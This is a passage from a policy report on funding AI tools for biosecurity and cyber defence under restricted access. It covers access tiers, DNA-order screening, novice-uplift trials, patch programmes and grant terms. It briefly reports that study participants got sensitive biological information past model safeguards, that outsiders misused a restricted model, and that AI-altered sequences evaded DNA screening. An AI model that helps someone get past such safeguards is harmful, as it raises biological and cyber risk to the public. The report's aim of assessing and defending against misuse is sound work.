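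In May, OpenAI added a programme that pays for vetted developers to use the model (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). One of the first recipients, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software that screens DNA orders. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also lists CEPI, which was then working on vaccines during an Ebola outbreak. Fourth Eon fits the access test well because a few approved people use the model and DNA manufacturers get only the screening product.

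The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, has published a more general scheme. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) divides tools into four risk levels and sets easier conditions for hosted tools than for downloadable ones.

| Risk level | Example | Who can download the model | Who can use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
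| 2, low | General model of many forms of life, with no laboratory validation | People with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one virus used in gene therapy and probably wouldn't work on others | Affiliated people with a reason to use it | People with a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens and new laboratory data about them | Affiliated people with a specific project that needs it | Affiliated people with a reason to use it |

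A developer might confirm an affiliation by checking an institutional email address. It could confirm that someone has a reason to use the tool by holding a video call and looking up the person's publications. It could verify a specific project by asking for grant documents and contacting a colleague who knows the plans. These checks are lighter than the ones Anthropic uses for its red-team tier, although a level 4 tool could do far more harm than most hacking tools. Carter and Butchello note that DNA manufacturers already do more for their riskiest orders, often asking for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer.

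The levels also depend on judgement. There is no established method for rating these tools, and most developers lack the expertise to rate their own without help. A funder could pay for an outside assessment before the developer trains the model, while the design can still change.

Biologists disagree about how much safeguards can add to vetting. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that filters are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. They propose three tiers of user checks, modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. By contrast, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of whether models refuse the right requests. Of its 542 prompts, 249 are so dangerous that a model should refuse them no matter who asks, and another 149 should be answered only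 for verified researchers.

Both positions can be right, because they mostly concern different tools. A chatbot receives questions in ordinary language, and experts can agree that some of them need no answer, but a protein-design tool may receive a string of letters that no filter can interpret. For chatbots, at least, restrictions hinder defenders less in biology than in hacking, because a vaccine researcher can do most of her work without the most dangerous answers, while a penetration tester needs working attacks.

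### Withheld training data

A developer can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of a model altogether. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested that leaving data on viruses and toxins out of training might prevent dangerous designs.

The best-known attempt is Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and its partners released with open weights in 2025. They excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Later work by outside researchers suggests that this exclusion has only partly worked, because anyone with the weights can train the model further.

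This method is attractive because nobody has to vet the users. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. Such viruses may one day help treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

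That success also complicates the risk rating. Carter and Butchello give an untested general model as their example of level 2, but say that laboratory validation of a model's new designs may justify a higher level. A model's rating can therefore rise after its release, when its developer can no longer take back the weights.

Withholding training data also hurts a defensive project because it denies the model's skill to vaccine designers as well as attackers, so it isn't differential access. The developer could train a second version on the full data and let vetted researchers use it through a hosted service, but the developer would then have to protect that restricted model.

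More than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the most sensitive biological data by the time GPT-Rosalind came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats a proposal in *Science* on governing such data as complementary to NTI's rules for tools. Someone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent, so controlling the tool does little if the data are public. Many pathogen genomes are already public. Control seems more practical for new laboratory results, such as measurements of how changes to a virus affect it, which are also the data these models most lack.

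### Screening DNA orders without revealing the list

Laboratories often order DNA from manufacturers, many of which compare each order with a list of hazardous sequences before filling it. Publishing the whole list could draw attention to hazards that few people know about. Customers also want to keep their orders secret, since an order can reveal what a drug company is working on.

SecureDNA, a free DNA screening service run by a non-profit foundation, keeps both the customer's order and the hazard list secret. The DNA manufacturer's computer splits an order into short pieces and converts each piece *x* into a value *H*(*x*). It disguises this value by raising it to a random power *r*, then sends *H*(*x*)ʳ to several servers that each hold part of a secret key *k*. Their combined replies give *H*(*x*)ʳᵏ. The computer then removes *r* to get *H*(*x*)ᵏ, and another server checks whether this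 matches an entry in a hazard list that went through the same process. The arithmetic makes it impractical to work backwards to *x*, *r* or *k*.

SecureDNA keeps the order hidden from the servers and the list hidden from the manufacturer. An ordinary hash, like those Anthropic publishes for unpatched flaws, wouldn't be enough to hide the list, because anyone who obtained the hashed list could hash the genomes in public databases and look for matches. With SecureDNA, testing each guess requires the servers that hold the key.

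Every answer still reveals something about the list, so a person with unlimited queries could learn which known sequences are on it and, eventually, where it has gaps. The main concern is targeted queries, because reconstructing the list by blind guessing is not feasible when even a 40-letter stretch of DNA has 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, possibilities. The servers can cap requests from each account, and a reviewer can look into accounts with an unusual number of rejections. Manufacturers' employees have the best opportunity to probe the system, so a funder should ask how a screening service vets manufacturers as well as how manufacturers vet customers.

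Research into the weaknesses of screening needs similar care. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Microsoft researchers tested whether AI-altered sequences could get past screening software. Several makers of the software improved it before the study came out. The team judged that some of its data and tools could help people evade screening, so it arranged for a biosecurity organisation, IBBIS, to share them in tiers.

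Output-only release can also work for planning a response to an outbreak. Carter and Butchello describe a US national laboratory with a model that simulates epidemics using detailed information about the American population. Government agencies request a scenario, and the laboratory's staff run it and brief them on the results. The agencies get expert help interpreting the results, but the model needs so much computing power that the laboratory can handle only a limited number of requests, which would be a serious weakness in a fast-moving outbreak.

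### How much attackers would gain

The best laboratory evidence is about novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that used a harmless virus to model how a laboratory produces viruses.

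Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes in total are weak evidence about which group did better. One more success with AI and one fewer without it would have reversed the order. The 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

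Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The team later pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The team chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few participants had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

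The trial probably overstates what a novice could do alone, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. But it may understate how much newer models could help them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, while 2026 models were more accurate. Bad advice therefore held the novices back as well as their lack of practical skill, and better models may correct the advice. No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have reported results yet.

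AI made a much larger difference in work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. A funder shouldn't use the accuracy ratio as an estimate of laboratory success. The research organisation METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models Hong and colleagues' participants used, had outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions.

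Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training could gain more, because they ask better questions and notice bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but they could check this for only one task, and nearly all participants were close to beginners. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that AI agents can now run some specialised design tools for people who couldn't operate them before, and that they let experts test many more designs.

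NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that large biological models remain poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. This makes the models less useful to attackers, but also to vaccine designers, who want the same predictions. An applicant who says that a tool is excellent for anticipating new variants but useless to an attacker should have to explain why.

### Open science and poorer laboratories

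Biologists have good reasons for sharing their tools. Other scientists need the code, data and weights to check a result or build on it, and most journals and many funders require authors to share them. The national laboratory with the epidemic model found few journals that would publish its results without the model. A grant that requires restricted access can therefore harm a young researcher's career, unless the funder agrees with a journal in advance on how reviewers will get access to the work.

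Vetting favours large, established institutions here too. A reviewer may not recognise a new laboratory in Malawi with no website and few publications. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed asked for flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted people rather than automated checks to make the decisions. If reviewers deny a tool for detecting outbreaks to the laboratory nearest to a new disease, the rest of the world can also lose time to respond.

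Open weights don't solve this by themselves, because a laboratory needs computing power and skilled staff to run them. A free hosted service can reach more people than a download. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, and academic and other non-commercial users can also download the weights. A funder who insists on hosting should expect to pay for the computers, user checks and several years of maintenance, because a university group usually can't.

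Who runs the service also matters. Some of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed doubted that foreign scientists would trust a platform run by the US government, and one said researchers might fear losing funding if they revealed what they worked on. In autumn 2026, the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A lab like this gives a government more say over access than a company programme does, but scientists in poorer countries would still need someone else to grant them access.

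### Which numbers have to change

The comparisons with open release and with not building the tool carry over to biology unchanged, and so does the preference for hosted tools.

The failure rates and lag times from cybersecurity are only placeholders. No comparable record of leaks from biological programmes seems to exist, and the four to seven months that open models take to match closed ones at hacking is not evidence of how long they would take at virus design. A funder should probably test a wider range of values and require a lower failure rate for any tool at level 3 or 4. A software company can usually repair a flaw after an attack reveals it, but a vaccine that arrives 11 months after an outbreak begins comes too late for many people.

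The benefits of biological tools are different too. Vaccines and early warnings also work against natural outbreaks, so a biological tool can be worth funding even if nobody ever plans an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters put the chance of a human-caused outbreak twice as high if a repeat of the laboratory trial were to show a fivefold gain from AI.

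As an example with invented figures, suppose a country expects three serious outbreaks over a century, two natural and one caused by people, all equally harmful. If openly releasing a tool doubled the number caused by people, the total would rise to four, and the tool would have to reduce the harm from each outbreak by 25% to break even. If restricting access prevented 90% of that increase, the total would be 3.1, and a reduction of about 3% would be enough.

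Openly releasing a tool that mainly detects outbreaks may add almost nothing to the number of attacks, while each laboratory denied access makes the warnings worse, so most such tools should probably be open. An openly released tool that designs changes to dangerous viruses has to meet something closer to the 25% threshold, and very few are likely to be that useful.

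## Using the test in a funding decision

A funder can apply most of the access test by adding a few questions to an ordinary application. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, for example, asks which AI models a team wants to use, how it will share its results and what it could do with different amounts of money. The form doesn't ask what an attacker could do with those results.

### The assessment

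IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends that developers assess a model's capabilities first, then choose defenders and controls. A funder can save time by starting instead with the form of release, because the application usually states it and the answer may make later questions unnecessary. For example, a team that publishes only patches doesn't need a system for vetting users.

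| Step | What to ask for | Answers that should stop the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Form of release | A sample of the output, and a list of places where the weights and findings are stored | The applicant promises restricted access but plans to publish the weights |
| Users | Written criteria, the first 20 intended users, and the name of the person who can refuse one | Anyone who pays gets in |
| Failure rate | A list of suppliers and contractors with access, and the results of a drill | The builder can't tell who received what, or can't close an account |
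| Head start | A test against the best free model on the project's own task | A free model does as well, and the applicant still refuses to open the tool |
| Expected fixes | Letters from the people who would make the repairs, and a budget for their time | Nobody has agreed to receive the findings |
| Comparison with open release | Estimates of the extra repairs and extra attacks if anyone could use the tool | Open release does better at every plausible value, and the applicant won't consider it |
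| Comparison with no project | Estimates of what attackers and defenders would find anyway | The project does more harm than good over most of the plausible range |

An applicant can correct some of these answers within a week, for instance by listing its contractors. Others, such as a business plan that depends on selling to any buyer, usually mean the project is wrong for this kind of funding.

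It is worth following up the letters about repairs by phone, because maintainers have had different experiences with the same tools. Daniel Stenberg found that most of the Anthropic reports he had analysed for curl weren't vulnerabilities. But he credited the company's free scanner with helping to find one of curl's most serious flaws in years, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). A developer of wolfSSL, an encryption library, counted two false alarms in 74 reports.

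With this material, the funder can estimate how much attackers could do with no project, with restricted access and with open release. Repeating the estimate with pessimistic and optimistic inputs helps show whether a single uncertain input changes the decision. If one does, a small first grant to measure it is probably the best use of the money.

The next three projects are invented, and so are their figures unless a source is named. Two of the projects use the earlier count of openings, which weights each flaw that attackers know about by the share of machines that still have it.

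### A patch service for hospital suppliers

A team wants to use an AI model to find and repair flaws in software that hospitals buy, such as scheduling systems and programs that store scans. The team's engineers review each patch and send it to the supplier. Nobody outside the team uses the model.

Suppose the team finds 400 flaws in two years and writes patches for 300. Suppliers ship 70% of those, or 210, and half of the affected machines install each one. Attackers would have found 15% of the flaws anyway, and they work out 10% of the others from the patches.

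The 70% acceptance rate is close to that of Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits. By 25 October, maintainers had accepted 466 of the project's 679 patches, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). But the project had 1,995 findings by then, about three for every patch, so expecting 300 patches for 400 flaws is optimistic.

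The patch service would reduce the number of openings attackers have from 60 to about 53. If the team published its tool and this raised the attackers' share of the flaws from 15% to 25%, attackers would have about 82 openings. Only the suppliers can repair their own code, so publishing the tool probably wouldn't produce many more patches.

The result depends mainly on the share of machines that install the patches. If 70% install them rather than half, the service closes about 17 openings instead of seven. Below about 36%, it creates more openings than it closes. Writing fewer patches makes the gain smaller but can't turn it into a loss. The funder should therefore ask a few hospitals for their update records before it asks the team for a better model. It should also steer the team towards code that attackers are likely to search. With half the machines updated, the service does harm if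 attackers would have found fewer than 9% of the flaws themselves.

Hospitals have good reason to install patches slowly. Exame reports that Trail of Bits found 21 regressions (things a change broke or made worse) in more than 130 changes that maintainers had merged. None weakened a security protection, but 16 affected how the software worked. A hospital can't risk that in a system that schedules surgery, so the budget needs to cover testing at the suppliers and perhaps at some hospitals.

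Attackers move fast once somebody publishes a demonstration exploit. *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026) cites a study by the security company CrowdStrike of attacks on flaws with public demonstrations in the first half of 2026. CrowdStrike found that 88% of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of the demonstration. The team should keep its own demonstrations private until most hospitals have updated.

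This project deserves funding if its hospitals install updates reasonably well. The funder could pay half at the start and the rest once the first 20 patches have reached at least half of the affected machines.

### An automated penetration tester

A start-up plans to sell a hosted product that breaks into a company's network, with permission, and reports how it got in. Suppose the product has 60 vetted customers, all security firms, and each uses it to test 20 clients a year. Each client has a 5% yearly chance of a serious break-in, and fixing what the product finds lowers this to 4%. Across the 1,200 clients, the product prevents 12 break-ins a year.

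Suppose also that attackers get into a customer's account once every two years on average and use it for two weeks before the start-up notices. In that time they break into three more organisations a week than they could have with a free model. The expected harm is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 extra break-ins a year, so the product prevents a net nine break-ins a year.

The result depends most on how quickly the start-up is assumed to notice misuse. The benefit disappears if it takes eight weeks, and at six months the product causes 39 break-ins a year while preventing 12. Two weeks may be too optimistic for a small company, given that outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview for that long without Anthropic stopping them. The start-up could make misuse harder by checking that the client has permission before each test, for example by requiring the client to place a code on the target network, which an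 intruder couldn't do before breaking in.

Publishing the product would be much worse. If ten criminal groups each used it at a tenth of the rate above for the six months before a free equivalent appeared, they would commit 78 extra break-ins. Even if five times as many clients got tested, the testing would prevent only about 30 break-ins in the same period.

The start-up also needs a model it is allowed to use for penetration testing. Anthropic currently accepts applications for products that customers can't direct, but only for defensive work, and it puts penetration testing in its red-team tier. The start-up would have to run the tests with its own staff as a managed service, or use another company's model.

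Ridge Security, which sells automated testing, is a similar company. Futurum Group's *Ridge Security’s Entry into Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* describes its acceptance into the programme as giving its product access to Claude's "full dual-use capabilities". But by default, admission covers only work on a member's own systems. An investor who hears that a start-up "is in the programme" should ask to see the separate approval for the product it sells.

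### A vulnerability finder with open weights

A university group wants to train a small model that finds flaws in open-source programs, and to publish the weights so maintainers can run it on their own machines. This may be the case where publishing the model is better than restricting it to vetted defenders.

Suppose the programs contain 1,000 flaws, and attackers can already find 30% of them with GLM-5.3. If the group let only vetted projects use the new model, maintainers would patch 10% of the flaws. If it published the weights, maintainers would patch 30%, but attackers would find 32%, because the new model is cheaper to run. As in the earlier examples, 60% of machines install each patch, and attackers use the patches to work out 10% of the flaws they didn't know about. In the second row of the table, the new model is instead much stronger than GLM-5.3, so publishing it lets attackers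 find 45%.

| Strength of the new model | Openings with no project | Openings with vetted projects only | Openings with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as GLM-5.3 | 300 | 285 | 271 |
| Much stronger | 300 | 285 | 376 |

This case depends on how much attackers gain over the tools they already have. Publishing is better than vetting if the attackers' share is below about 34%. The group can get some idea of that share by testing its model alongside GLM-5.3 on private code.

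Small models may add little for attackers. The security company depthfirst says that its system found 12 flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, with "previous-generation models" and about $1,000 of computing. It says this is about a tenth of what Anthropic reported spending on the same program. The company sells the system, and attackers would need to build one like it, but they could do so without a new model.

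Publishing the weights doesn't help if maintainers can't patch fast enough. If they patched only 12% of the flaws, open release would leave attackers with about 300 openings, the same as without the project. The funder should therefore pay for some maintainers' time as well as the training.

The stronger model should stay restricted at first. But once somebody else publishes an equally good one, attackers will find 45% of the flaws whatever the group does. Publishing would then leave 376 openings, compared with 425 if the group kept vetting users and 450 if it had never built the model. The agreement therefore needs to let the group publish the weights later.

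### What current funders offer and require

Two AI companies announced most of the recent funding for this work that comes with published conditions. The table covers four of their 2026 commitments.

| Commitment | Form | What recipients need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April, up to $100 million | Credits for Mythos Preview | A place in Project Glasswing or its group of additional participants, and defensive work to do |
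| Anthropic, April, $4 million | Donations to open-source organisations | Anthropic chose the recipients |
| Anthropic, August, $35 million | Credits for Claude | A project that helps open-source maintainers secure their software |
| OpenAI, February, $10 million | Credits for its models | A record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure |

Credits make up $145 million of the $149 million, or about 97%. They pay for model use at the company's own prices, so they presumably cost the company less than their face value. They are useful for finding flaws and drafting patches, but a hospital can't use them to hire someone to install updates.

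Anthropic asked the partners receiving the April credits to share information and best practices "to the extent they're able". Once the credits run out, partners pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

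The August money is the Defender Advantage Fund. Anthropic will use it to fund patches for flaws in widely used projects, automation that other projects can copy, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. It is starting with a few large pilot grants. TNW (2026) writes that this money "points at the real bottleneck", though it too comes only as credits.

OpenAI gives its $10 million through the grant programme whose form has no question about attackers. Applicants need milestones, a budget and a plan to share the results. The first recipients were Socket, Semgrep, Trail of Bits and Calif, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Calif built the FreeBSD exploit after the patch came out, so the programme's ban on offensive projects evidently doesn't exclude a firm that also writes exploits. That seems sensible, but it shows that a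 funder can learn little from a project's label.

Larger offers followed. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water utilities, local governments, community banks and other defenders with little money. Organisations use OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* to explain what they protect and how credits would help, but applying guarantees neither funding nor model access. Anthropic offered state and local governments $15 million in credits. Smaller bodies can apply for up to $100,000 each, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*.

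Cash for maintainers is scarcer. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four other organisations, partly because automated tools were sending maintainers more reports than they could handle. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said in the announcement that "grant funding alone" wouldn't solve the problem. He also wanted people to help sort the reports.

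### Terms for the agreement

The companies' published terms already include some of what a funder needs. The other terms suggested here are proposals, and a lawyer would have to adapt them to the country and the type of deal.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) let recipients use a grant only for the approved project and forbid them to transfer or sell credits. Anthropic removes companies from its verification programme if they serve customers through a product it hasn't approved. A funder could go a little further and require its written consent before the builder admits a new kind of user, gives users more control over the model, publishes weights or switches to a much stronger model. The agreement should also set a deadline for the funder's reply, perhaps ten working days, so that harmless updates aren't held up.

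A sale can give the tool to someone the funder never assessed. OpenAI's grant terms bar recipients from transferring their rights without its written consent. Its commercial contract with the programming start-up Cursor had a stronger clause, which gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after "a change of control", as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. OpenAI used the clause after SpaceX bought Cursor in August. It proposed to end access on 12 November, which it said was the longest notice the contract allowed (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026).

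Cancelling works when the supplier still hosts the model. If a start-up holds its own weights, a buyer receives the files, so the funder needs the buyer to accept the access limit before the sale closes. A clause could name a custodian, such as a university or a government laboratory, to take over the weights and code if no buyer agrees. The start-up would then delete its copies. Insolvency is harder because whoever runs the failed company has a duty to raise money for its creditors. In the United States, bankruptcy law also generally overrides clauses that end a contract because one side has gone bankrupt. Arranging custody when the funder pays the first instalment is therefore safer than relying on a promise about what will happen later.

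None of these grant terms requires recipients to report a leak. But OpenAI can end a grant immediately if it decides that the recipient's participation exposes anyone to a risk of harm. A funder that wants the same power needs to hear about problems first, so it could ask for a report within 24 hours of any suspected unauthorised use, listing the affected accounts and everyone the builder has warned. The report should leave out the details of unpatched flaws. On its form for Daybreak credits, OpenAI likewise tells applicants not to submit vulnerabilities.

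The proposal for outside security testing is a yearly test by a firm the funder chooses, plus an unannounced drill on an approved account. The vendor-questionnaire article recommends asking security companies for the median and 95th-percentile time they take to contain an attack. The 95th percentile matters more for a restricted tool, because one six-month leak can do more damage than ten one-day leaks. The article also suggests asking how many repairs failed their first check.

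The security programme run by GitHub, the code-hosting site, is a good example of staged payments. Each open-source project gets $10,000, with $6,000 paid during the training and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six and 12 months, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. A funder could reserve half of a grant for repairs and release it as each fix passes a test run by someone other than the fix's author. Paying a fixed sum for each patch would be a mistake, since it would reward teams for repairing trivial flaws.

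The agreement should also settle who pays when a patch breaks something. *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* reports that the terms of Anthropic's free scanner limit the company's liability to $1,000 and warn that a suggested patch may break the code. That limit is reasonable for a free service, but a hospital supplier will want someone to accept liability for much more.

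Finally, the restriction should end on a set date unless the funder renews it. Anthropic sets similar deadlines for publishing the vulnerabilities it reports. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, partly because other people are increasingly finding the same flaws with their own models (Help Net Security, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). But the company was still holding some serious reports that had passed the 90-day deadline, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. A deadline is easy to miss if nothing happens automatically when it passes, so a funder could have the restriction lapse after 12 months unless a new test shows that the tool still gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

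### Investors who want more users

Most software companies earn more as they add customers, so investors in a start-up that vets its customers will push it to approve more of them. Would-be customers will push for access too. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Even a donor can create this pressure. OpenAI aims to have defenders use its $1 billion within six months, which gives its staff a reason to approve applications quickly.

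Suppose the penetration-testing start-up adds 240 smaller firms as customers, each with five clients. That doubles the number of clients, so the product prevents 24 break-ins a year instead of 12. But if weaker checks make each new customer twice as likely to have its account misused, the new customers add four misuse incidents a year, which cause 24 extra break-ins. With five times as many customers, the product goes from preventing a net nine break-ins a year to causing a net three.

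The start-up can increase its revenue without letting more people direct the tool. Its staff, or the 60 firms it already trusts, could test the smaller firms' clients and sell those clients the reports. This costs more in salaries, and some investors won't accept the lower profit. If the start-up needs thousands of direct users to survive, the funder should assess the project as though the tool were open to everyone, because it probably will be.

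Companies sometimes widen access for reasons other than investor pressure. In September, OpenAI said it would approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half price. Blue refuses most advanced attack requests, so approving a whole class of defenders for Blue is much less risky than approving them for Red.

### Start-ups that depend on a laboratory's model

A start-up that uses another company's model can promise to limit access carefully and then lose control over that limit. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow Anthropic to change or end its trusted-access programmes, or any customer's participation in them. Anthropic might also release the same capability to everyone, which would end the head start that the investor paid for.

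The June 2026 export order showed how fast customers can lose access to a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The shutdown frustrated customers in the security and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies that build a controlled model into their tools may have duties of their own. A start-up with one foreign engineer could break the rules even if it sells nothing abroad.

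This objection is largely right, and no contract between a funder and a start-up can remove the problem. But the dependence also has advantages, because a large laboratory watches for misuse and can close accounts, and a ten-person company may do these things badly. The start-up still controls its list of users, its findings, and the software that turns a general model into a useful tool.

A funder can ask to see the laboratory's written approval, then test how the product performs without it by having the applicant run it on its backup model for a week and report how many flaws it misses. Anthropic's other models kept working in June, so even an older model from the same supplier would have helped. If the product is useless on every other model, its value to an investor depends mostly on the laboratory's permission.

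### Restrictions that hide poor results

The access test assesses whether attackers can get the tool, so an applicant can do well on it by disclosing nothing. A project with excellent vetting and no useful results might then look better than an open one whose failures are public.

Restricted programmes have had this problem. Glasswing at first limited what partners could tell outsiders, but Anthropic eased those limits in May, as Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported. Politicians and others had objected that the limits could leave smaller organisations worse off. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to the company that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks, according to Quartz (2026).

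Publishing more data made the programme's weaknesses easier to see. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to its public ledger, but only 15 were newly marked as fixed, according to the VulnCheck analysis in Infosecurity Magazine. When Anthropic launched new programmes in October, it said "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Both statements are more useful to a funder than a claim about thousands of secret discoveries.

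A funder can require the applicant to prove the tool's benefit as well as its restriction to vetted defenders. Every quarter, the applicant would publish counts of findings, false alarms, shipped patches and updated machines, with hashes for the flaws that are still secret. An independent reviewer would read a random sample of the secret reports. The funding agreement would also protect anyone who tells the owner of vulnerable software about a flaw.

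These checks cost money, and a very small grant may not justify a paid reviewer. In that case, the funder could ask two maintainers who received the project's findings whether they would want more of them.
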